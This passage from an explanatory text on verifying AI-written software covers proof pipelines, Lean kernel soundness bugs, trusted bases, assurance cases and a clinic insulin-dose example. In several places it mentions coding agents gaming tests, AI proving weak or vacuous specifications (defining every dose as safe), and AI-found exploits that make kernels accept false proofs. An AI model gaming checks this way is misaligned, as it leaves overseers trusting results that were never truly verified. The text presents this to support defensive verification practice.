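4. Another program converts this into a *state machine*, a list of the system's modes and the events that move it from one to another.
5. Templates turn these models into input for three verifiers.
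6. The verifiers run, and an audit looks for claims that are trivially true.
7. The system turns each failure into an instruction to Claude, which corrects the Java and starts the cycle again.

Each verifier looks for different faults. Dafny checks the contract of each change of mode. FDR4 searches the state machine for deadlocks, where it can't respond to any event, and for endless internal loops. Isabelle, a proof assistant, proves that every mode has something it can do next. In one robot's software, the final mode was empty. Dafny and FDR4 accepted it, but the Isabelle proof failed until Claude added an idle step. (The empty mode was harmless in the Java itself.)

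Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on controllers for a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The controllers had between 23 and 81 requirements and at most 618 lines of code. In all 15 runs, the code passed every check after two or three rounds. None of the 30 programs that Claude wrote in a single attempt passed every check. FORGE's success depended on feedback from the verifiers. When the system withheld their results and passed on only compiler errors and similar faults, all 15 final programs failed at least one verifier.

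The audit for trivial claims was also useful, because the original templates had produced claims that were simply "true". Without stronger templates and the audit, the first round of every run would have looked like a success.

The proofs fall short of showing that the software meets its requirements, because FORGE generates Dafny's contracts from the Java. If Claude had written the wrong safety distance, the contract would probably contain the same wrong distance. The record linking requirements to code can reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reveal one that Claude implemented incorrectly. Tests that a model writes after reading its own code have a similar problem.

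The proofs are also about the extracted models, which nobody has proved equivalent to the Java. FORGE at least converts the Java with fixed rules, and it restricts the Java to forms that the rules can handle. *AutoSpec* (2026) warns that the meaning may change when an AI does the translation. Serbanuta and his colleagues tested for such changes by running both versions of 105 of their programs, and found no disagreement in 19,555 cases. Wei and colleagues present their results as evidence for an engineer to review and trace, and don't claim that this evidence is enough for certification.

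### Should proof be the standard?

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thinks that AI-written software should routinely come with proofs. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he argues that AI produces code faster than people can review it, and that tests can't fill the gap because an AI can fit its code to any fixed set of them, whereas a proof covers every input. He says people seldom wrote proofs because of the work involved, which AI is now removing. His example is an AI that rewrote a compression library in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

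De Moura wants people to put their effort into specifications instead of code. They could often start with a simple, slow program that is obviously correct, then have the AI write a fast one and prove that the two always give the same result. He also wants the checker to be open source, small enough to audit, and independent of the company that supplies the AI. De Moura has an interest in Lean's success, but he writes that his goal would be met just as well if something better replaced it.

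His argument is strongest for software such as compression, encryption and databases, where many people rely on the same code and the requirements are stable and easy to state. His claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" is weaker. An AI can't get a false theorem past a sound checker, but it can prove a weak one, as the programs without postconditions show. He also argues that proving code exposes wrong assumptions. In the dose routine, the proof attempt exposed the division by zero, but it would not have exposed the unit error as long as the contract described glucose as a number without a unit.

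The same goes for his claim that verified components fit together safely. Suppose one component reads the meter, another calculates the dose, and each has a proof. They fit together safely only if their shared contract specifies the unit. If it doesn't, the patient still gets 2.75 units even though both proofs are valid.

Cost used to be the main objection to proving code correct. Erfan and colleagues cite 11 person-years for the proof of seL4, a small operating-system core. At $1.20 per theorem, the objection no longer holds for short routines like the clinic's. It still applies to large systems, since no agent could finish some of the projects in *Vero*. It also applies to the time of people who can judge a specification, because they are scarce and cheaper proofs will create more work for them.

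A related objection is that requirements change. Each time the clinic alters the rules, somebody has to revise the contract, and the old proof no longer applies. This matters less now that AI makes it easier to prove the new version, but the clinic still has to review the revised contract. If a product's users are still discovering what they want, a detailed contract may be obsolete within a week. In that case it makes sense to prove only the few rules that shouldn't change, such as the cap on the dose.

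The objection that AI does least to answer concerns the physical world. The clinic ultimately cares about the patient's glucose, and the code controls only a number on a screen. A theorem about glucose needs a model of how the body responds. The simplest one takes the clinic's own figures at face value:

later glucose = glucose + carbohydrate × sensitivity / ratio − sensitivity × (dose + active)

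Substituting the dose formula into this equation cancels every term except the target, so we can prove that the patient will end up exactly on target whenever the dose is within its limits. For the sample patient, the meal raises the reading of 180 by 240, and the 7 new units and 1 active unit lower it by 320, which leaves 100.

If the patient has been exercising, each unit might lower glucose by 45 instead of 40. The meal still adds 240, but the insulin now takes away 360, leaving the patient at 60, which is dangerously low. The code hasn't changed and the theorem is still true, but its assumption about sensitivity no longer fits this patient. A more detailed model would reduce the error but not remove it, because somebody would still have to measure whether the model fits. De Moura also asks who decides what "correct" means for a medical device, which no proof can answer. A contract can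 record the clinic's choice of 100 as the target but can't justify it.

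## What a machine-checked proof depends on

Even with the right contract, a valid proof isn't enough to protect the patient, because some program has to check the proof and others have to run the code. The *trusted base* of a guarantee is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee doesn't cover.

### From the axioms to the phone

Suppose an AI writes the clinic's routine in Lean and proves that the dose is always between 0 and 10 units. The clinic then compiles the routine into an app for patients' phones.

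| Layer | What it does | What a fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | Supply the statements that proofs may assume | A false axiom makes every claim provable, including a cap on a routine that has none |
| Kernel | Checks each step of the proof | It accepts an invalid proof, and the routine can return 12 units |
| Compiler | Turns the source code into instructions for the phone | The app skips the cap, although the source code applies it |
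| Runtime library | Handles memory, files and large numbers while the app runs | It overwrites the patient's sensitivity with other data |
| Operating system and hardware | Run everything above | One flipped bit turns a stored 7 into 15 |
| Unverified code around the routine | Reads the meter, stores settings and displays the dose | The routine gets yesterday's reading and calculates the right dose for it |

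A mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true depends on the first two layers and on the computer that runs the check. *Trust*, a guide to what Lean users rely on, distinguishes trusting a proof from trusting a compiled program. The kernel can check a proof about the routine's source code without compiling the routine. But once the app is on a phone, the clinic also depends on Lean's compiler, which translates the routine into C, and on a second compiler for the C code. It also depends on any fast, hand-written code that Lean substitutes for a function's official definition.

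Because the kernel checks the finished proof, the trusted base doesn't include the AI that wrote it or the programs that helped the AI search for it.

### lean-zip

De Moura uses lean-zip, a compression library, as an example of verified AI-written software. Ten AI agents rewrote zlib in Lean and proved the result correct. De Moura (2026) described this in the slides *Lean* as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of the main theorems, that decompression restores the original, applies to any data smaller than 1 gigabyte.

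The slides also say that the AI's version passed zlib's test suite before the AI proved anything. Those tests matter because this theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that left the data unchanged.

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent attack lean-zip over a weekend, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* on his site, kirancodes.me. He first removed the proofs and documentation, because Claude might stop early if the files showed that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers with sanitizers on for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote 48 files modelled on past attacks on zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime library and a crash in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives.

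The crash happened because lean-zip's archive parser didn't check the content size recorded in the ZIP file. A tiny file with an absurdly large recorded size made the program request more memory than the computer had. The standard unzip tool checks for this. Nobody had proved anything about lean-zip's parser, so the crash doesn't contradict any of the proofs.

The runtime error is more worrying because it affected other programs. When a function that reserves memory received an extremely large size, it miscalculated and reserved far too little, so a program could write past the end of the block. Attackers can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to then. More proofs about lean-zip would not have found it, since they would all have assumed that the runtime worked.

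It is hard to tell how much the proofs contributed to the verified code's impressive lack of memory errors. Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs, and Gopinathan had no unverified Lean library for comparison. Claude, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed the result to Lean's type system. Even the unproved archive parser didn't misuse memory itself. The 3/n rule also can't convert the 106 million clean runs into a failure rate, because a fuzzer chooses inputs to break the program rather than to resemble real use.

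Gopinathan compares the case with CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. Researchers who tested CompCert in 2011 found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages.

A dispute over cryptographic software followed a similar pattern. Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company that uses formal verification. Cryspen replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Both may be right, since the vulnerabilities could be in unverified code, but a customer who installs a library is exposed to all of its code. Someone who buys "verified" software therefore needs a list of the parts that the proofs cover. In the clinic's app, the code that reads the meter corresponds to the archive parser, and it deserves the most testing.

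### A false disproof of Collatz

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

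The disproof was invalid because the official kernel had failed to check one part of certain complicated data types, which let a malformed expression through. Three days later Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The Lean team had a fix ready within an hour (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The team released a corrected version, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, the same day.

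Nanoda didn't have this fault, but the disproof got past an older version of it through a different one, which its developers had fixed about a week earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's fault. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work, since it took two separate faults to defeat two of them, but that people must keep all of them up to date.

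Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, is less impressed by independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that Lean's kernel does too much. He likens the extra checker to a spare car towed on a trailer, which then breaks down as well, and he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed.

Two days later, de Moura's postmortem gave some counterexamples. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a security-focused AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Researchers were deliberately looking for these faults, so Paulson may still be right about proofs that people submit in earnest. His criticism of the design also seems fair, because each extra task the kernel performs is another place where a fault can occur. Lean's developers are now working on simpler kernels.

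Selsam then used OpenAI's internal models to find three more faults that let Lean accept a false proof, and the Lean team fixed them by September. According to the release notes for *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, two were in the kernel and one was in the runtime library. Nanoda rejected false proofs based on the first kernel fault but accepted one based on the second. The runtime fault didn't affect it because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. The team believes that lean4lean doesn't have the second kernel fault. Old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, could also make Lean accept wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases used one of these versions until *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*.

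Other proof assistants have faults too. In March 2026, people working with AI found seven in Rocq, which is also widely used. So many faults are being found partly because AI has become much better at finding bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that very few serious faults had been found in Lean's kernel in earlier years. He has also not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

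### Compiled code that differs from its definition

In August 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found a way to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines of Lean. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces the false proof to a function that cuts a piece out of a text. In an extreme case, the function's logical definition gave an empty text while its compiled code returned the whole text. Lean lets a proof use the result of compiled code as a fact, so the two results produced a contradiction, which could be used to prove any statement.

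The fault was outside the kernel. A proof that relies on compiled code has an extra axiom, which appeared in this case when the company listed the proof's axioms. The Lean team merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch itself within five days.

Listing the axioms protects people who rely on a proof but not people who run a program. If the clinic's app had used the faulty function, the proofs would have described the logical definition while the phone ran the compiled code, and the list of axioms would have looked normal. Testing the compiled app is the obvious remedy. For one patient's settings, the clinic could compare the app's output with the proved formula on all 23 million combinations of meal, glucose and active insulin.

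### Checking a proof from an untrusted author

Lean's official guidance, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, separates honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This is a sensible precaution, given how often coding agents have gamed tests that they could not pass honestly. For a proof of this kind, the clinic should take five steps:

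1. Read the statement of the theorem and every definition it uses, and keep them in a file that the author of the proof can't change.
2. List the axioms. Lean has three standard ones, called `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The name `sorryAx` means that the proof has a gap, and a name containing `_native` means that it trusts compiled code. Any other name is an assumption that somebody added.
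3. Recheck the proof in a clean, isolated environment. Building a Lean project runs its author's code, which could delete files or alter the statement.
4. Use several independent kernels, all up to date.
5. Record the exact version of Lean, of each library and of each kernel, so that others can repeat the check. When somebody announces a fault, check the proof again with the corrected versions.

A tool called comparator automates much of this. The clinic gives it a trusted file containing the statement, and the AI supplies a second file containing the proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool checks that the statement and its definitions are the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The clinic must not compile the AI's file on the same machine before running comparator, because code in that file could alter the trusted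 one.

The third and fourth steps stop different faults. The release notes for *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* list five definite soundness faults, which could let a false proof through. Comparator's isolated check was enough to stop three of them. The other two, including the Collatz fault, could get past comparator unless it also ran another kernel.

Since October 2026, Lean has come with four extra kernels, and one command runs them all. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes two that have proofs of their own. Claude wrote the first, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, and proved that it never accepts a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. This is a little circular, since Lean's official kernel checked that proof. But a fault in con-leche would have gone unnoticed only if the proof also happened to exploit a fault in the official kernel.

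The second, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into Rust, so a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime is unlikely to affect both. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

Con-leche checks Mathlib, which has about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds. De Moura warns that the extra kernels can't yet handle the largest projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines. The proof for a dose routine would be far smaller than either.

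A kernel cannot check that a formal statement says what it is meant to say, and for some theorems checking this is a lot of work. Buzzard's post on Xena describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is famously long. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the AI managed to prove it.

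That reasoning works when a mistake in the statement makes it false. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and no valid proof of it exists. But a mistake can also make a statement too easy to prove. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The faulty version allowed 3 and 3 as the two primes for every even number from 6 upwards, and it passed all six kernel checks.

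The trick replaced an exact equation with a subtraction that stops at zero. Lean subtracts natural numbers this way, so 6 − 20 is 0. The clinic could do the same by accident. If its contract treated glucose as a natural number, a patient at 60 with a target of 100 would have a difference of 0 instead of −40. For the sample meal, the contract would then require 5 units, while the clinic's formula gives 4. The AI could write code that meets this contract and prove that it does, and every kernel would correctly accept the proof.

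The clinic should also write the definitions itself. Comparator allows a statement to leave a definition blank for the author to fill in, and Reservoir warns that authors can exploit this. For example, someone asked to fill a blank with "true" or "false", depending on whether the Riemann hypothesis holds, could insert the hypothesis itself and prove the two equivalent. An AI asked to define "safe dose" could define every dose as safe.

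### The remaining risk

An unverified app also depends on a compiler, a runtime library, an operating system and a phone. If the routine is proved correct, the clinic no longer has to trust the routine's own code, but it does have to trust the axioms and the kernel. Using Lean for the app may add some risk, because Lean's compiler and runtime have far fewer users than Java's and probably have more undiscovered faults.

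False proofs based on the kernel faults of 2026 needed carefully constructed input, so an honest mistake would be very unlikely to trigger a fault. Suppose the clinic is 90% confident that the routine meets its contract, and that one in 1,000 routines that break the contract would come with a false proof that every kernel accepts. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented and probably too high. If every correct routine comes with a proof, an accepted proof has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and raises the clinic's confidence to about 99.99%. By comparison, a pass on tests that a model wrote after reading its own faulty code had a likelihood ratio of about 1.16.

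The clinic can also repeat a proof check with little effort, which it can't do with a code review. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, a security advisory on the Collatz fault, Brossard (2026) warns that organisations that had used Lean proofs as evidence for safety or security certification could not rely on them until they had rechecked them on a corrected kernel. Rechecking a short proof takes minutes.

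The contract is a much larger risk. A 1% chance that it requires the wrong dose for some patients would be about 90 times the risk remaining from the kernels in this example. The real chance may well be higher, since Bursuc and colleagues found fault with roughly a quarter of the specifications they inspected by hand. Having someone who knows the clinic's patients and meters carefully read the contract again would therefore improve safety far more than adding another kernel.

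## Assurance cases as a way of joining the evidence

The clinic has to decide whether patients can safely use the app. By this point it may have a review record, test results, an upper limit on the failure rate and a proof, but these support different claims, and none of them is that the app is safe for patients. An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the question is safety.

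Every assurance case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a precise statement that could be true or false. Evidence is something people have observed or established, such as a test result or a checked proof. An argument is the reason some evidence, or some smaller claims, are enough to support a larger claim. Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. An assurance case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

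The argument is the easiest part to leave out, because passing its tests seems enough to show that a routine is safe. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) therefore attach to most steps a *side-claim* that states the conditions under which the step is valid. When an argument considers hazards one by one, the side-claim is usually that the list of hazards is complete.

### A case for the dose routine

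Let the top claim be that the app's mealtime doses are acceptably safe for the clinic's adult patients, where "acceptably safe" means fewer than one dangerous dose in a million. The clinic divides the claim by hazard:

| Hazard | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Huge overdose | The app never recommends more than 10 units | A Lean proof that several kernels accept, and tests of the separate cap |
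| Miscalculated dose | The app's dose matches the clinic's formula | A comparison of the compiled app with the formula on 23 million combinations |
| Two doses for one meal | The app subtracts insulin that is still active | A code review, and tests with doses an hour apart |
| Wrong settings | Each patient's ratio, sensitivity and target are the prescribed ones | A nurse's signed comparison with the patient's record |

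The side-claim is that the app could not seriously harm a patient in any other way. A programmer and a manager have reviewed and approved the list.

Even if all of this evidence is genuine, a patient whose meter sends 10.0 mmol/L would still get 2.75 units instead of 7. A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim, or the argument for it, might be wrong. The relevant defeater here is "the interface does not fix the glucose unit". The meter sends only a number, and nothing in the app establishes its unit. This undermines the second row, because all 23 million combinations were in mg/dL, and the side-claim, because nobody listed a misread meter as a hazard.

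More tests in mg/dL would not answer the defeater. Neither would another proof about the cap, or approval from a second reviewer who sees only the same code. The clinic needs evidence that would come out differently if the defeater were true:

- The contract requires a unit with every reading, and the app returns an error without one.
- The installed app gives 7 units for 180 mg/dL, 7 units for 10.0 mmol/L, and an error for a bare 10.0.
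- Somebody has listed the meters that patients own and sent a reading from each model to the app.

A meter could still label a reading with the wrong unit. The guard that blocks any number below 40 would catch most of these readings, as long as its message prompts the patient to check the unit. If the app treated the reading as a real low and advised sugar, it would raise a glucose level that is already 180.

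### Assurance 2.0

Someone who already knows the fault can easily raise the right defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 requires a search for defeaters. People must refute each one, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it openly as a remaining risk.

They require *indefeasible* confidence, which means that no credible new information would change the judgement. The clinic's first case fails this standard because learning that one patient owns a mmol/L meter would overturn it. Indefeasible confidence can still leave some uncertainty, since a sensor may fail or reviewers may make mistakes, but the case should already have accounted for those possibilities.

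Nobody can inspect information they don't yet have, so in practice the standard means that capable people looked hard for defeaters and resolved all the ones they found. How much confidence that justifies depends on who looked, because three programmers could search for a week without thinking of meters sold abroad.

Doubts that remain when an assurance case is finished are called *residual*, and people have to justify ignoring them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) sort these doubts by risk in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. A significant doubt is too serious to leave as residual. A minor doubt is acceptable alone, but many together might not be. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code-analysis tool may be acceptable even if a hundred are not. Negligible doubts, such as warnings about style, are harmless in any number.

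### Putting a number on confidence

The same December 2025 report sets out a way to estimate the probability that a claim is true. It works upwards from the evidence, and at each step

confidence in a claim = combined confidence in its subclaims × confidence in the side-claim

An assessor can also multiply by a further factor if the inference itself is uncertain. The method's main novelty is that it combines subclaims differently depending on why the argument has several of them. Doubt is 1 minus confidence.

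| Relation between the subclaims | Combined confidence |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence for the same claim | 1 − (doubt 1 × doubt 2 × …) |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk | share 1 × confidence 1 + share 2 × confidence 2 + … |
| Each depends on the ones before it | confidence 1 × confidence 2 given 1 × … |
| Evidence for the same claim that may overlap completely | The highest single confidence |

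Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case divided by hazard. They suppose that 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both at once. An assessor is 90%, 95% and 80% confident, respectively, that the system handles these. Weighting each confidence by its share of the risk gives a combined confidence of 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 95 + 0.1 × 80, or 90.5%. If the assessor is 99% confident that the division is complete, the combined confidence falls to 89.6%.

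This figure is a weighted average, so it can be higher than the confidence in the weakest part. The probability that *all* the hazards are under control cannot exceed 80% here. Bloomfield and Rushby's older method, which adds up the doubts, gives a floor of 65% before the side-claim is counted. They no longer recommend it for general use, because its results fall with every layer of the argument, but they keep it as a warning signal. For a decision about insulin, it seems wise to calculate both.

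The formula for independent evidence can understate confidence when the assessor isn't sure the evidence is independent. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an analysis tool gives 90%. If they are independent, multiplying their doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. But if the assessor is only 90% sure that they are independent, the formula gives just under 90%, less than testing alone. This is because multiplying by confidence in the side-claim treats the evidence as worthless if the side-claim is false, although overlapping evidence would still justify 95% confidence. An assessor who isn't sure of independence should therefore use the last row of the table.

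When pieces of evidence depend on each other in more complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby use a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram of which uncertain facts affect which others. In their example, which uses invented figures, a correct system passes its tests 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33% of the time, largely because the test oracle is poor. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3. Requiring a testable specification before testing starts cuts the 33% to 13% and raises the ratio to about 7.5.

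Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve earlier methods of this kind and found that small changes to the examples produced absurd results. Averaging can hide a weak claim among strong ones. If a case weights 20 hazards equally, with 99% confidence that each of 19 is handled and 5% confidence that the app handles units correctly, the average is still 94%. The average can also depend on how someone divides the argument. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. In one method, cutting confidence in a hazard list from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

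Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 calculates confidence only after people have judged the argument sound, so a claim with 5% confidence would have stopped the process. They call the splitting example contrived, because hazards divide naturally and smaller pieces of evidence would earn less confidence. They also point out that their formula multiplies by confidence in the side-claim, so overall confidence in the hazard list example would fall to almost nothing.

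The last reply is convincing. A simpler answer to the splitting problem than theirs is to weight claims by risk instead of counting them. Splitting one hazard into ten claims then leaves its total weight unchanged. Their reply about weak claims is right, but it makes the safeguard depend on the judgement made beforehand. If the clinic mistakenly rates its confidence about units at 99%, no formula will reveal the mistake.

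The numbers are still useful for comparing one improvement with another. *Quantifying Confidence* also includes a formula for what a doubtful case implies about risk:

risk = confidence × risk if the case is right + doubt × risk if the case is wrong

Suppose the clinic's case supports a rate of one dangerous dose in a million, and the clinic is 93% confident in the case. If the case is wrong, the rate is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 71 in a million, and 70 of those come from the chance that the case is wrong. Even if the case supported a rate ten times lower, the overall risk would only fall to about 70 in a million.

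### The Nimrod inquiry

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably reached a hot air duct. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that a competent safety case would have been the best chance to prevent the Nimrod accident. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems presented the work as finished without making clear that it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to remind people to look for risks.

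People who already believe that an aircraft is safe will write much the same document whether or not it is. The document's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, which makes it almost worthless as evidence, however long it is. The same problem arises when someone asks an AI to "write a safety case showing that this app is safe", because the request already contains the conclusion and the model can produce a complete document within minutes.

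### When AI writes or judges the case

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, the NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that language models are fit for these uses. They found 14 publications, eight of which described a study of how well the models perform. They concluded that nobody had demonstrated that the models were fit for these uses and that such tools remained experimental.

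In four of the publications, models answered questions about the notation of assurance cases, such as how many kinds of element a diagram has. The answers are in online manuals, and knowing them doesn't make anyone competent at safety work. In six, the test was whether a model could reproduce parts of an argument that people had written. The examples were small academic exercises that left out much of what real certification involves, and they came from papers older than the models, so the models might have been recalling them.

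Models have improved a lot since May 2025, which weakens Graydon and Lehman's expectation that models would struggle with unusual cases. Their criticism of the studies holds up better, because a stronger model could also score well by matching an old example. Their argument about effort also holds up better. They argue that the hard part of a safety case is the thinking, and that automating the typing may save little effort while tempting people to skip the thinking.

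Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… ..would AI do any better?*, considers whether people produce good cases despite that difficulty or because of it. If the difficulty doesn't help, AI simply saves labour. But the clinic's staff might discover the mmol/L meters while arguing over the hazard list, and they would lose that chance if an AI wrote the list for them. Bloomfield thinks that engineers must justify using AI for now but may one day have to justify not using it.

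Finding defeaters is a more promising use of a model. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) proposed a system called CoDefeater to do this because they were concerned that gaps in assurance cases lead to false confidence. Graydon and Lehman describe a study in which a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The model completely identified more than half of the defeaters that people had listed.

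A rate like that would be unacceptable for a tool that approves cases, but it may be fine for one that only raises objections. If a model wrongly suggests that a meter might send a negative number, an engineer can check and dismiss the idea in a minute, whereas a correct objection may save a patient. This holds only if people don't treat a lack of objections as evidence that the case is sound. A reviewer who reads "no further defeaters found" and stops looking is worse off than one with no tool. Too many false alarms can also make real problems harder to find, as the maintainers of curl found with AI-written bug reports.

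The clinic can reduce the first danger by having its staff write their own list of defeaters before they see the model's. It should also compare the model with simpler aids. Graydon and Lehman suggest that a checklist of common defeaters might work just as well, and such a checklist would surely include the question "Which unit is each input in?"

It is harder to trust a model to judge a whole case. The studies in the NASA survey mostly compared models' output with something people had written, which doesn't show whether a model can tell a sound case from an unsound one. A more direct test would be to plant flaws in some cases, such as a missing hazard or a test result that doesn't support its claim, as the clinic can do for its code reviewers. Until someone does this for cases like the clinic's, the best guide is probably code review, where recent models approved more than half of the wrong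 changes in one experiment.

It is safer to have the model translate the claims and a conventional program check them. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* mentions one version, in which a language model turns the claims into a formal network of concepts and a logic program checks them for contradictions. This could expose a case that gives glucose in mg/dL in one place and mmol/L in another, but not one that never gives a unit.

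### Choosing the evidence for each piece of work

In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) divides a project into small units of work and asks whether AI should take part in each one and what evidence people need before accepting the result. The framework, published in October 2026, has five types, one of which has two forms.

| Type | How the unit works | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
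| A | AI produces the result, and a fixed check accepts or rejects it | An approved formal version of the requirement, and reasons to trust the checker |
| B | AI produces the result, and a statistical score decides | A recurring task, a fixed model version, trusted labels for a sample, and monitoring for changes |
| C, adjudicate | AI writes a draft, and an authorised person accepts or rejects it | The person's identity and authority, their reasons, and a record of what the AI contributed |
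| C, assist | A person produces the result with advice from AI | The same as for adjudication |
| D | An established conventional tool produces the result | Validation of the tool, and use within its limits |
| E | People do the work without AI | A record that no AI output contributed |

Tan also labels each supporting condition by the kind of evidence behind it: a mathematical proof, data, a decision by somebody with authority, or an engineering assumption backed by tests or reviews. The labels prevent readers from mistaking an approval for a proof. If the evidence for a unit is missing, people do the work as they did before AI.

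The types guarantee different things, so they can't be ranked. Type A guarantees that each accepted result meets the formal requirement, if the checker is sound. Type C guarantees only that the right person made the decision, and that person may be wrong. In the clinic's project, proving the cap would be type A and approving the contract would be type C. The dose routine can't be type B, because the clinic needs only one and has no population of similar routines to sample.

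For recurring work, Tan derives a condition under which AI with a check improves on the old process:

improvement ≥ share accepted × (old error rate on those cases − errors the check lets through − specification gap)

The specification gap is the share of accepted results that satisfy the written requirement but not the real one. The formula assumes that rejected cases go as well as they did before. Suppose AI drafts weekly summaries of patients' readings and the check accepts 90% of them. Among the accepted cases, staff used to make mistakes in 2%, the check misses errors in 0.5%, and the gap is 1%. The share of good summaries then rises by at least 0.45 percentage points. If the gap is 2%, the formula doesn't guarantee an improvement. The old error rate must be the rate for the accepted cases, because these may be the easy ones that staff seldom got wrong.

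Tan tried the framework on a structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam along a wing. The project had 17 units: one of type A, six of type D and ten of type C. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generated the spar's geometry, and a fixed check measured the result. Before the run, Tan had tested the check on 32 cases, including deliberately altered designs that it had to reject. Claude's first attempt passed all 23 of the check's measurements.

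Conventional software then calculated the stresses. It divides the spar into a mesh of small pieces, and a result is trustworthy only if it stays about the same when the mesh gets finer. Tan's rule, set in advance, allowed a change of at most 5% and excluded the area where the spar is clamped, because a stress peak there can keep growing as the mesh gets finer.

With that area excluded, the highest stress in one part of the spar was at the opposite end, where the load enters. It rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals as the mesh got finer, a change of 25.9% relative to the higher figure. That figure was still only 53% of the material's limit, so someone checking only the size of the stress would have passed it. The result had not settled under the rule, and Tan referred it to engineering judgement.

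The rule was flawed because it accounted for problems at only one end of the spar. AI had helped draft the criteria, and Tan had approved them. A later calculation showed that the stress away from both ends had barely changed, from 179.4 to 179.7, but Tan did not use this result to change the verdict. Because the rule had been set beforehand, no one could adjust it to make the spar pass.

This demonstrates discipline well, but it is one run of one project in which the same person wrote, approved and judged the criteria. Tan does not claim that the spar is safe or that the method saves work. The flaw was visible because it happened to produce an unstable number. The clinic's unit error produces 2.75 units every time, so a stability rule would not expose it.

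### Safety arguments about AI systems

Sometimes the decision is whether to accept an AI system itself. NASA advises its projects not to use AI for safety-critical purposes unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented AI safety case. AI developers have begun to publish similar arguments about their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning aims that their developers did not intend.

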